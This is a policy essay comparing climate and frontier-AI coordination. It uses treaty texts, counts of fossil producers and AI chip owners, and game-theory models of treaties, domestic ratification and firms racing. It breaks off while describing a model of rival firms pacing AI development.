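# Firms versus states as the key actors in climate and AI coordination

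## How climate and frontier AI are organised, and the question that follows

Governments deal with climate change mainly as a problem between states. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, so no country can protect its own climate alone, and nearly every country has negotiated over emissions under a United Nations treaty since 1992. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by contrast, come from a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, and a government can in principle regulate a company on its own soil without asking any other government. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes AI easier to restrain than carbon dioxide. Their field, AI governance, covers the laws, standards, treaties and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

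### The climate treaties

The parent treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). In its preamble, published in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the member states, called Parties, acknowledge that climate change is "a common concern of humankind" and note that developed countries had produced the largest share of emissions up to then. The Parties meet once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). According to ABC News's *What to know about COP31* (2026), much of the work there has gone into the details of the Paris Agreement, a second treaty that the Parties adopted under the convention in 2015. Its aim is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Of the convention's 198 Parties, 194 have joined the agreement, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page.

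Article 20 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* allows only states and regional economic integration organisations, such as the European Union, to join. Power companies, cities and US states such as California cannot. They may attend meetings as observers unless a third of the Parties present object, but only Parties take decisions.

The 31st COP, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, showed what the rule means in practice. That January, the United States had left the Paris Agreement for the second time, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside it, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. The United States sent no delegation, but ABC News reported that more than 100 American governors, mayors and other officials had signed up to go. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, described US politicians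 there promising that their country would return to the agreement "with humility". None of them could commit the United States to anything. A governor and a legislature can, however, make the power stations in their own state burn less coal, which no diplomat in Antalya can do. A climate agreement needs both the power to make promises to other states and the separate power to give orders to emitters.

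The promises follow a five-year cycle, described in UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*. Each Party writes its own target, a "nationally determined contribution". Article 4 requires the Party to prepare and communicate one, submit a new one every five years and make each more ambitious than the last. It also requires domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the target, but does not oblige the Party to achieve it. Under Article 13, the Party reports its emissions and progress, and technical experts review the report. Every five years from 2023, the Parties jointly assess their collective progress, and each then decides for itself how to respond. There is a compliance committee, but Article 15 makes it "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

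An earlier treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, had set binding targets. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, explains the looser design that followed as a way to bring in as many countries as possible, and adds that most of them have missed their targets (Schiff 2026, in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*).

At this point in the cycle, the target is only an entry in a public registry and has not yet reduced emissions. The government now has to turn it into rules for people and firms that were not parties to the treaty. If it has promised to cut emissions by a third, it will need a carbon price or an emission limit for power stations and factories, a fuel standard for cars, a subsidy or building code that gets households to replace their boilers, and a policy to reduce methane from farmers' cattle. The treaty leaves the choice of tools to each country. *To Address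 AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, lists much the same measures and notes that they are all "multiplied by every country on Earth". It adds that carbon prices have proved hard to enact, and that most progress has come from an untidy mix of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. Some polluters even pass up insulation that would save them money, so governments end up adding mandates to the incentives. These problems are domestic rather than diplomatic, and they can cause a state to miss its target even when it fully intends to meet it.

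### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main phase of training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in text, computer code and other data, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. Later, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers. A large run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer must also pay for many smaller experiments, electricity and sought-after researchers. Schiff reports the concern that only the wealthiest companies can now afford this.

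Universities once did much of this work. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, traced the change in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models; in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind, one of its laboratories. OpenAI, the firm behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. A little over three years later it set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit's board, in which investors could earn a limited return. It said the purpose was "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". The sums have since grown. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*,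 a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment for 2025 to reach $98 billion. Together, they write, the two countries outspend the rest of the world.

AI has no treaty equivalent to the Paris Agreement on emissions. At world level there are mostly principles, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024. As Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns*, the resolution only encourages companies to obey the laws that apply to them. Schiff judges the emerging arrangement closest to the climate model, with shared international goals and wide national freedom over the details. That seems right about the international level, but below it a climate target has to reach millions of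 emitters, while a rule about frontier training has to reach a few firms.

### The basic terms and three relations

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever takes it. The owner of a coal plant keeps the revenue from emissions that warm the climate for everyone. A frontier AI developer that skips a month of safety tests releases its model sooner. If the model later helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

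Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising restraint oneself. When everyone has reason to free-ride, the result is a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. Suppose each of ten equal parties can take a precaution that costs it $4 and saves every party, itself included, $1. If all ten take it, each gains $10, pays $4 and comes out $6 ahead. But whatever the others do, a party that drops out saves $4 and loses only $1, so all ten drop out and gain nothing.

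If the ten are firms in one country, their government can end the problem with a single law that requires the precaution and fines any firm that skips it. No firm has to trust the others, and all of them are better off than without the law.

If the ten are states instead, there is no government above them to pass the law. Each state may control its own firms perfectly and still decline to order the precaution, because ordering it costs the country 4 and brings it a benefit of only 1. This is the interstate problem, the part of a coordination problem that remains even if every state regulates its own firms perfectly in its own interest.

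The example contains three relationships. The first is among firms inside one country, which are usually rivals, and each might accept a slower pace if it knew that the others would. The second is between a state and its own firms, where it is uncertain whether the government wants to restrain them, whether it knows enough to do it well, and whether they will obey. The third is between states. Domestic regulation, meaning binding rules that one government, national or sub-national, imposes on firms within its reach, works on the first two. Its reach can extend past the border, as when the European Union sets terms for American companies that sell there. But a race between an American and a Chinese developer is mostly an interstate matter, because neither government can bind both.

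The size of the interstate part depends on where the harm occurs. In the example, each state keeps one tenth of the benefit of its own precaution. If it kept half, it would give up 4 to gain 5, so it would act without a treaty. A country that would suffer much of the damage from its own firms' accidents therefore has a selfish reason to regulate them.

Leakage has the opposite effect. It occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place where the restriction does not apply. For example, a cement maker shuts a kiln under a carbon tax, and a plant abroad that does not pay the tax takes over the orders. In AI, a developer might move its training runs to another country, or its customers might switch to a foreign rival. The state that regulated then loses the business, which raises its cost above 4, and it may still suffer the harm.

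Domestic regulation could fix failures of AI coordination between firms in the same country, or between a government and its own firms, but not failures between states. The central question is which failures belong to each group.

### Chesterman's three causes

Chesterman's explanation of why AI governance fails is a good test of the distinction, because he lists three causes without sorting them by it. In his Just Security essay, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, he asked why the many guidelines and ethical principles issued since about 2016 had done so little to slow the release of more powerful systems.

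He starts with the shift of power from public to private hands. Companies now do the fundamental research as well as the selling, and profit gives them a reason to release products early. This cause is domestic, arising between rival firms and between those firms and a government that has fewer experts and less money. *Silicon Sovereigns* gives it even more weight, suggesting that the divide between public and private may matter more than the one between East and West or North and South. Yet the remedies he considers there don't need any foreign government's consent. A government can break up a company, as by his account China did between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. It can also nationalise one, as Britain did in 1858 with the East India Company, which had its own army. If private power were the only problem, a determined enough government could deal with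 it at home.

Chesterman's next cause is that most states are wary of regulating hard, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Although the visible failure is a domestic legislature not passing a law, this is a problem between states if the fear is accurate, because the fear of leakage would be much weaker if all the states with serious AI industries adopted the same rule at the same time. If a legislature overestimates how easily its firms could leave, it can correct that mistake without a treaty. Chesterman does not measure how much activity would move. He observes that no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, and suggests that this is either because the threat does not seem immediate or because a ban would push the research elsewhere. Only the second explanation involves other states. He also allows that the EU and China are big enough, or single-minded enough, to impose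 tough controls regardless.

The remaining cause is the weakness of global processes for handling collective-action problems, with climate as his prime example. That one plainly lies between states. He adds a complaint about international organisations, which are ill-suited to the direct participation of companies and often hostile to it; if the dominant actors cannot get a seat at the table, he finds it hard to see much progress. The climate treaties make this less convincing than it sounds. Oil companies cannot sign the Paris Agreement either. Their governments sign, and then have the job of making them comply. Keeping firms out of a treaty is fatal only where governments cannot bind their own firms, and that is private power over again, a domestic weakness that shows up in a diplomatic setting. (There is a better argument for letting the firms in, which is that they hold most of the information.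 Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.)

Chesterman sums up his view as a tragedy in which the parties with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in restraining it, and vice versa. In the 2026 version, the two sides are technology companies and their users. On this account, any one government could end the tragedy by taking the users' side, which raises the question of why so few do. Chesterman attributes this partly to the fear of falling behind geopolitical rivals, so his explanation also depends on what other states do.

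Answers differ over which relationship decides the outcome. One view is that the few firms can settle the matter among themselves. Schiff sees a similar belief, that industry is best placed to lead AI governance, in bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI. Another view is that national law can settle most of it. This fits Chesterman's remark in Just Security that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time, though he thinks consistent limits on weaponised or uncontainable AI would need some global coordination. The bleakest view is that rivalry between states decides everything. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that competition between the United States and China had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, and that perhaps only a crisis would restart them. They grant that Washington can regulate its own industry if it chooses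 to, but they think this is exactly why it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty.

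## How many actors there are, by measured share

The contrast between millions of emitters and a handful of AI firms compares opposite ends of two supply chains. A driver emits carbon by burning petrol that others pumped and refined, which puts her at the end of one chain, while an AI developer is near the start of the other because it makes something that other people go on to use. A fairer comparison would count the actors at the same point of regulation in both, meaning the place in the supply chain where a rule applies.

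### Fossil fuel producers

The carbon supply chain starts with the operators of wells and mines. The best count of them is Carbon Majors, a database that Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first released in 2013 and that the think tank InfluenceMap now updates every year. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, published in January 2026, attributes just over half of the world's 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to 32 producers. It took 38 producers to reach half in 2019, and more than 40 between 2005 and 2013. Mergers explain part of the change. The biggest producers have also grown, and almost two thirds of the 32 had higher emissions in 2024 than in 2023.

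InfluenceMap takes each company's output of oil, gas and coal, mostly from the company's own reports, and multiplies it by the carbon that each type of fuel releases when burned. It then adds emissions from the company's own operations, such as flaring at oil fields, methane leaks and fuel burned to run equipment. For cement, it counts only the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in the kiln, because it already counts the kiln's fuel under that fuel's producer. To avoid counting the same oil twice, it credits each company only with its own share of production and leaves out oil that the company bought from others to refine or resell.

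Nearly 90% of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database come from customers burning the companies' products. Suppose Saudi Aramco pumps a barrel of oil, a South Korean refinery turns it into petrol and a commuter in Seoul burns it. South Korea reports the exhaust emissions in its national inventory under the climate convention, while Carbon Majors assigns them to Aramco.

Saying that 32 companies *cause* half of all emissions leaves out the choices of drivers, governments and other producers. The commuter chose to drive, and her government influenced whether she could take a train instead. If Aramco had pumped less, the price of oil would have risen a little and another producer might have pumped more, so world emissions would have fallen by less than Aramco's entry in the table. This matters much less when the count is used to guide regulation, because it still shows how many organisations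 bring the carbon out of the ground, and coal that stays in the mine cannot be burned.

State-owned companies hold 16 of the top 20 places among the 32. Another belongs to "China (Cement)", a national industry whose output InfluenceMap treats as production by the state itself. The other three belong to the investor-owned companies ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell. Across all 166 active producers in the database, the 70 state-owned companies account for 53.4% of global fossil carbon dioxide and the 94 investor-owned ones for 23.7%.

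The picture of a government facing a powerful private industry suits Chesterman's account of AI but applies to less than a quarter of the world's fossil carbon. When Saudi Arabia restrains Aramco, it gives up its own income. InfluenceMap also scores how actively companies engage with climate policy, and the state-owned producers it assessed averaged 13%, compared with 34% for the investor-owned ones. InfluenceMap interprets the gap as a lack of transparency. State-owned producers may also have less need to lobby in public because the governments that own them make the rules.

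These owners also negotiate as states. At COP30 in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but producer countries blocked it. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reported that governments opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters. The small number of producers did not make agreement easier, because those whose consent mattered most also had the most to lose.

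The 32 producers are based in 18 states. China has ten, Russia and the United States have three each, Britain has two, and the other 14 states, from Algeria to Norway, have one each. All the Chinese and North American producers in InfluenceMap's database together account for about a third of global fossil carbon dioxide emissions, according to its regional figures, so even a complete agreement between China and the United States would leave most of these emissions with producers based elsewhere.

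The number of producers rises quickly beyond the first half of emissions. The full list of 166 producers accounts for 80% of global fossil and cement emissions. Urgewald's *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List* (2024), a database from a German campaign group, lists 1,769 companies to cover 95% of world oil and gas production, though some of these run pipelines or power plants and produce no oil or gas.

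### From the mine to the exhaust pipe

A government can tax the fuel that enters its own economy, at the mine or at the border, without dealing with each of the world's producers. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) concludes that the United States could tax about 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points.

The argument for collecting a carbon tax "upstream", close to extraction, rests on two facts. First, a given amount of fossil fuel releases the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so a government can measure the fuel instead of the emissions. Second, the firm that sends a tax to the treasury need not be the one that bears it. If a carbon tax adds 40 cents to a gallon of petrol, the driver has the same reason to drive less whether the refinery or the filling station pays the tax. The government can therefore collect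 the tax upstream, where there are few firms, instead of "downstream", where people burn the fuel.

How much this helps depends on the fuel:

- **Oil.** The United States had 146 operating refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles. Taxing at the refinery replaces an impossible job with an easy one.
- **Gas.** There were almost 450,000 producing wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Imports and exports crossed the border at only 55 places.
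- **Coal.** There were 1,438 mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units. Power stations burned about 93% of the coal, so here the choice of point makes almost no difference to the count.

The mines, refineries, gas operators and border points add up to a little over 2,100, which leaves room for importers of refined fuels and other extras within a total of under 3,000. The figures date from 2006 to 2008 and some will have changed a good deal since, but cars would still far outnumber refineries after any plausible change.

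The remaining fifth of emissions is harder to tax. It includes methane from livestock and nitrous oxide from soils, which have no central collection point like a refinery. Metcalf and Weisbach thought that a tax could cover about half of it at modest extra cost, bringing total coverage close to 90%. A later US Treasury paper, covered in Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, put fossil fuel combustion at roughly 76% of US emissions and also judged that an excise tax could reach essentially all of it. The paper left out soils, livestock and deforestation. These sources make up a larger share of emissions in many developing countries, so an upstream tax covers less there.

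Governments have mostly regulated elsewhere, which is odd if so few points would be enough. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no carbon-pricing scheme worked upstream. The European Union's emissions trading system, which requires large emitters to hold a permit for each tonne they release, applies "midstream", to power stations and big industrial plants. China's national market, which opened in 2021 with power companies, is also midstream. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that the EU may have wanted to keep transport out because drivers already paid high fuel taxes, and that a midstream scheme lets politicians give free permits to industries that could otherwise block it.

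The phrase "millions of emitters" partly describes how governments chose to regulate. They could, at least on paper, have collected a carbon tax from only 3,000 taxpayers, but the cost would still have reached every driver and household, and therefore voters. A rule that covers a short list of firms is cheap to administer, but whether a legislature will pass it depends on who ends up paying.

### Chips, developers and users

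In AI, the firms at the start of the supply chain own chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing power ("compute") in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips came to roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American "hyperscalers", companies that build data centres on the largest scale, owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, much of it in chips Google designed. These shares are approximate because the data do not capture every owner.

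These shares count chip owners, and developers have to be counted separately. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. Google rents many of its chips to other firms and uses others for products that have little to do with its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind. Developers can also rent from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, another frontier developer. After the deal, a rule about owning those chips would still have applied to xAI, and only a rule about training models with them would have covered Anthropic.

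Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives estimates of developers' compute use, which it describes as more tentative than usual. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. Anthropic probably used more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the labs inside Google and Meta, these developers used somewhat less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, firms running open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and other work such as biology, robotics and Instagram feed recommendations.

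That share was lower than talk of a few AI giants suggests, but it was rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI assumes that two leading firms start with 20% of world compute between them and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. They double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could keep building enough data centres to sustain this growth without dramatic changes in the economy.

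All five of these developers belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The count by country depends on the definition of the frontier. If it means the largest stocks of compute, the United States has five developers, perhaps seven (Epoch AI could not tell how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own models), and no other country has any. Epoch AI points out that having the most chips is not the same as having the best models, and describes open-weight models such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as "not too far behind in quality". A definition based on capability would therefore include DeepSeek and probably other Chinese firms. A looser one would add Mistral in Paris and a few developers elsewhere. The number of countries varies with the definition, but the number of developers stays small.

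Hundreds of millions of people use AI models. Between these users and the developers, some companies run models on a developer's behalf. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI receives a share of some of the revenue but doesn't control how the machines are operated. Rules against using AI for fraud, or against a landlord's screening software wrongly rejecting tenants, have to apply to the users, who are so numerous that regulating them is much like regulating road traffic.

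### The counts side by side

| Point in the chain | Actors | What they account for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carbon** | | | |
| Largest fossil fuel and cement producers, world | 32, in 18 states | Just over half of fossil and cement CO2, 2024 | InfluenceMap |
| All active producers in the database, world | 166 | 80% of fossil and cement CO2, 2024 | InfluenceMap |
| Oil and gas companies, world | 1,769 | 95% of oil and gas production | Urgewald |
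| Upstream tax points, US | Fewer than 3,000 | About 80% of US greenhouse gases, 2006 | Metcalf and Weisbach |
| Coal-fired generating units, US | 1,470 | About 93% of US coal use | Metcalf and Weisbach |
| Motor vehicles, US | 247 million | Most of transport's 28% of US emissions | Metcalf and Weisbach |
| **AI** | | | |
| Largest chip owners, world | 5, in one state | 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
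| Developers with the most compute, world | 5, in one state | Under half of working AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Users, world | Hundreds of millions | Everyday use of the models | Epoch AI |

The contrast between millions of actors in carbon and a handful in AI comes mainly from counting carbon where people burn it and AI where firms make it. Most of the contrast disappears when both industries are measured at the same point. Each has hundreds of millions of actors downstream, and a few dozen at most upstream that account for half of the total. A regulator who can keep track of five firms can probably keep track of 32.

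The remaining difference is in where the firms are and who owns them. The leading fossil producers answer to 18 governments, many of which also own them. The leading chip owners and the developers with the most compute are private companies in one country, so a single legislature could write rules for all of them. No legislature has comparable power over carbon. Of everything in the counts, this difference best supports the view that domestic regulation could do for AI what it has not done for the climate.

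Regulating upstream works better for carbon than for AI. A tonne of coal has a known carbon content before it is burned, so a rule at the mine covers all the damage. A model has no comparable measure of harm when it leaves the developer. Rules for developers can require tests and safeguards, and they are the natural place to deal with dangers that arise during training, but some of the harm depends on what happens downstream, which a count of developers does not measure.

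The other difficulty is that share is a worse measure for AI than for emissions. Emissions add up, so if a group of countries controls 71% of them and cuts those to zero, the yearly damage falls by roughly 71%. Frontier AI is closer to a threshold, because the danger depends on whether even one actor outside the rules has enough compute to train a dangerous model. The 29% of compute outside the five American hyperscalers is nearly 6 million of 20 million H100 equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Those chips have many owners, some of them also American, and nobody could simply pool them for one training run. Even so, a share that would be a great achievement in climate policy could leave room for another frontier developer in a country that had not agreed to the rules.

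## What game theory says about few firms and few states

A country can have sensible reasons for refusing rules that would benefit everyone, itself included. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out when refusing is in a country's interest. The analyst lists the players, gives each a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The payoffs are assumptions, so a model can show what a set of incentives would lead to, but not whether the United States or China has those incentives.

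### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court can make a state join a treaty. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett argued that a treaty could therefore survive only if it were self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a group of identical states, suppose each state that restrains itself loses 1.5 and gives every state in the group, including itself, a benefit of 1. These numbers are simpler than Barrett's, but his reasoning still applies. A state that restrains itself alone ends up 0.5 worse off, so it has no reason to do so. If there are only two states and both restrain themselves, each gains 2 and loses 1.5, ending up 0.5 better off. A treaty between them holds because if one quit, the other would be restraining itself at a loss and would stop too, so the state that quit would lose its gain of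 0.5.

Ten states have far more to gain from restraint. If all ten restrain, each receives 10 and gives up 1.5, for a net gain of 8.5. But a state that leaves still receives 9 from the others and gives up nothing, so it does better by leaving. The other nine could threaten to abandon restraint in return, but each would then lose the 7.5 it still gains without the deserter, so they would rather continue. The threat doesn't deter any state from leaving, because every state can foresee this.

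A treaty of nine is unstable for the same reason, and so is every smaller treaty down to three members. A treaty of two is stable because if either member left, the other would lose by restraining and really would give up. This is the same number of members as when there were only two states in the world, and the other eight states now free-ride. Each free-rider gains 2 and each member gains 0.5, so the ten states together gain 17 out of a possible 85.

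Barrett's general rule is that the number of treaty members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d, where c is the cost of restraint to a state and d is what each member gains from one member's restraint. In his example, a state's restraint costs it 4 and gives every state 3, so two states sign, whether the world has two states or five.

The rule has an unwelcome consequence, which shows up if the cost changes while the benefit stays at 1:

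| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty, out of ten | Total gain if all ten restrain | Total gain under the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A treaty can include every state only when it is worth little. Each state stays in because the others would abandon the treaty if it left, and they would do that only if they had little to lose. Barrett writes that full cooperation among all the world's states works "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

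States deal with each other repeatedly, and game theorists have long known that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size by threatening never to cooperate again if someone cheats. Barrett argues that this threat fails between states because diplomats can always reopen the talks. A permanent breakdown hurts the punishers too, so they would offer the cheat a fresh start, and a threat that everyone expects to be negotiated away does not deter cheating. He worked out how large a group can be if the punishers must actually prefer punishing to forgiving. With the numbers used here, the limit is again two. Assuming that states always keep the treaties they sign does not solve the problem, because a state can still decline to sign this one.

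The number of firms never enters any of this. A state with one AI developer and a state with a hundred face the same choice if restraint costs them the same. Barrett limited his theory to states for a related reason. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can write a contract and a court can enforce it, so their deal does not have to be self-enforcing. (Where the law forbids it, they may be unable even to negotiate openly.)

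A small number of firms could still matter indirectly, by making restraint easier to administer and so lowering its cost. If the cost fell below 1, each state would restrain on its own, without a treaty. If it fell only from 1.5 to 1.1, the stable treaty would still have two members.

Two states can always reach full cooperation in Barrett's model, which is encouraging for AI if the United States and China are the only countries that matter. The result does not apply if ten countries could each host a frontier developer. The model also assumes that each cooperating state adds to the total benefit, which fits emissions better than frontier AI. Suppose instead that each of ten states gains 10 if all of them restrain and nothing if even one does not. If one state deserted, the other nine would stop too, because their restraint would be pointless. No state would therefore gain by deserting, and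 a treaty of ten can hold. However, any one government that doubts the danger can ruin the treaty for all the others.

Real treaties are larger than Barrett's model predicts. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries, and more than three quarters of agreements have more than five. This may be partly because many treaties demand little. Barrett cites the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that states comply so well because they avoid agreements that would require deep changes. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, also point out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds a world market for fuel and goods to a model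 that had never produced more than three signatories. With that change, stable agreements could become much larger, though this helps only if the extra members also bring total emissions down. The exact treaty size a model predicts therefore deserves little trust, but the reason treaties shrink, that people will not carry out a threat that hurts them, is much more reliable.

### Approval at home

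Barrett treats each state as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), instead described negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables, and Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home the "win-set".

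Suppose two countries are negotiating over how many months a new AI model must spend in testing before release. One country's legislature would accept up to six months, and the other's insists on at least three, so both would approve anything from three to six. If the first legislature lowers its limit to four months, its negotiator gets a better deal, because the other side has to settle for three or four. If it lowers the limit to two, no deal is possible. A narrow win-set, the range of agreements a legislature would approve, is an advantage in bargaining until it becomes so narrow that it prevents agreement.

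Approval can come without a democratic vote. Putnam's examples include the Japanese military, which had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930, so the idea applies to China as well as to the United States. The American rules are unusually strict. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block it.

Governments have another reason to distrust each other's promises. Barrett's free-riders stay out of agreements because they benefit more by doing so. Putnam adds "involuntary defection", in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but fails to get it approved at home. For example, a Chinese negotiator who fully trusted an American president might still doubt that the Senate would ratify a treaty.

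The number of firms does matter at the domestic table. Putnam expected the people most affected by an agreement to have special influence over its approval when its costs or benefits fall on a few. Slower AI development would cost a handful of developers heavily, while the reduction in risk would be spread thinly over everyone else. The developers therefore have much more reason to lobby than the public has to organise. Having so few firms makes a rule easy to enforce, but it may also make the rule harder to pass and harder to promise abroad.

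Divided opinion at home can also help a deal. Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised extra public spending and tax relief worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to end government control of its oil prices. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was too weak to win alone. In Putnam's account, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. American officials invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil. A foreign government's demand for slower AI development could similarly strengthen any developers or officials who already want it.

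### Two states and eight firms

A small example puts the firms and the states into one calculation. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Each of two states can let its AI industry race or make it stop. A state gains 10 by racing. The probability of a disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if only one does and zero if neither does. A disaster harms both states equally, wherever it starts. The table shows each state's expected payoff for three sizes of loss. The expected payoff is the state's gain from racing, if any, minus the probability of disaster times the loss.

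| Loss to each state | Both race | One races: the racer gets | One races: the other gets | Neither races | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −5 | 1 | −9 | 0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 200 | −10 | −2 | −12 | 0 | Do the same as the other |
| 300 | −20 | −8 | −18 | 0 | Stop, whatever the other does |

With a loss of 150, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival stops, and −5 instead of −9 if the rival races. So both states race and end up with −5 each, although each would have had 0 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem.

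If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, a state still races if its rival does, since −10 is better than −12. If it can count on the rival to stop, though, it now does better by stopping too, so neither state is tempted to cheat and each needs only confidence in the other. At a loss of 300, a state stops even if its rival races. Racing too would raise the probability of disaster from 6% to 10%, and four percentage points of 300 is 12, more than the 10 it would gain.

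If each state's industry is split into four equal firms, each firm gains 2.5 by racing. In a disaster, a firm loses everything it has, which is 20, and the public bears the rest of the country's losses, however large. Even if one firm's decision alone raised the probability of disaster from zero to 10%, the firm's expected loss would be 2, less than its gain of 2.5. All eight firms therefore race in every row of the table, including the last, where each country would be better off stopping even if the other raced.

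A pact among the firms would not help in this example, because they have no collective-action problem to solve. Each firm expects a payoff of 0.5 when all eight race and zero when none does. Together they gain 20 from racing and expect to lose only 16.

A national law closes this gap between the firms and their country. If the loss is 300, each government can order its four firms to stop, regardless of what the other government does, and the problem is solved. If it is 200, each government will give the order once it trusts the other to do the same, so an agreement has to provide assurance but hardly any punishment. If it is 150, each government would still let its firms race, and only an agreement between the two can solve this interstate problem. How much national regulation can do therefore depends on the size of the loss, not on the number of firms.

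Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the loss would be. More convincing evidence of danger could move both governments from the first row of the table to the last and make the treaty unnecessary. If both believe the loss would be below 100, they would rather race than stop together, so neither would want any treaty.

### When rival firms pace themselves

The firms in the example choose only once, but real developers choose repeatedly and can watch each other. The head of Anthropic called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Afterwards, in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government.

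The two economists, at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that can each choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The model also includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one, that the firms cannot change. Racing firms therefore pull away from the threshold, while firms that keep pace with it move at exactly speed g.

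There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face some risk of disaster at each moment, called the hazard. The hazard can jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the gap widens. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain too capable until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

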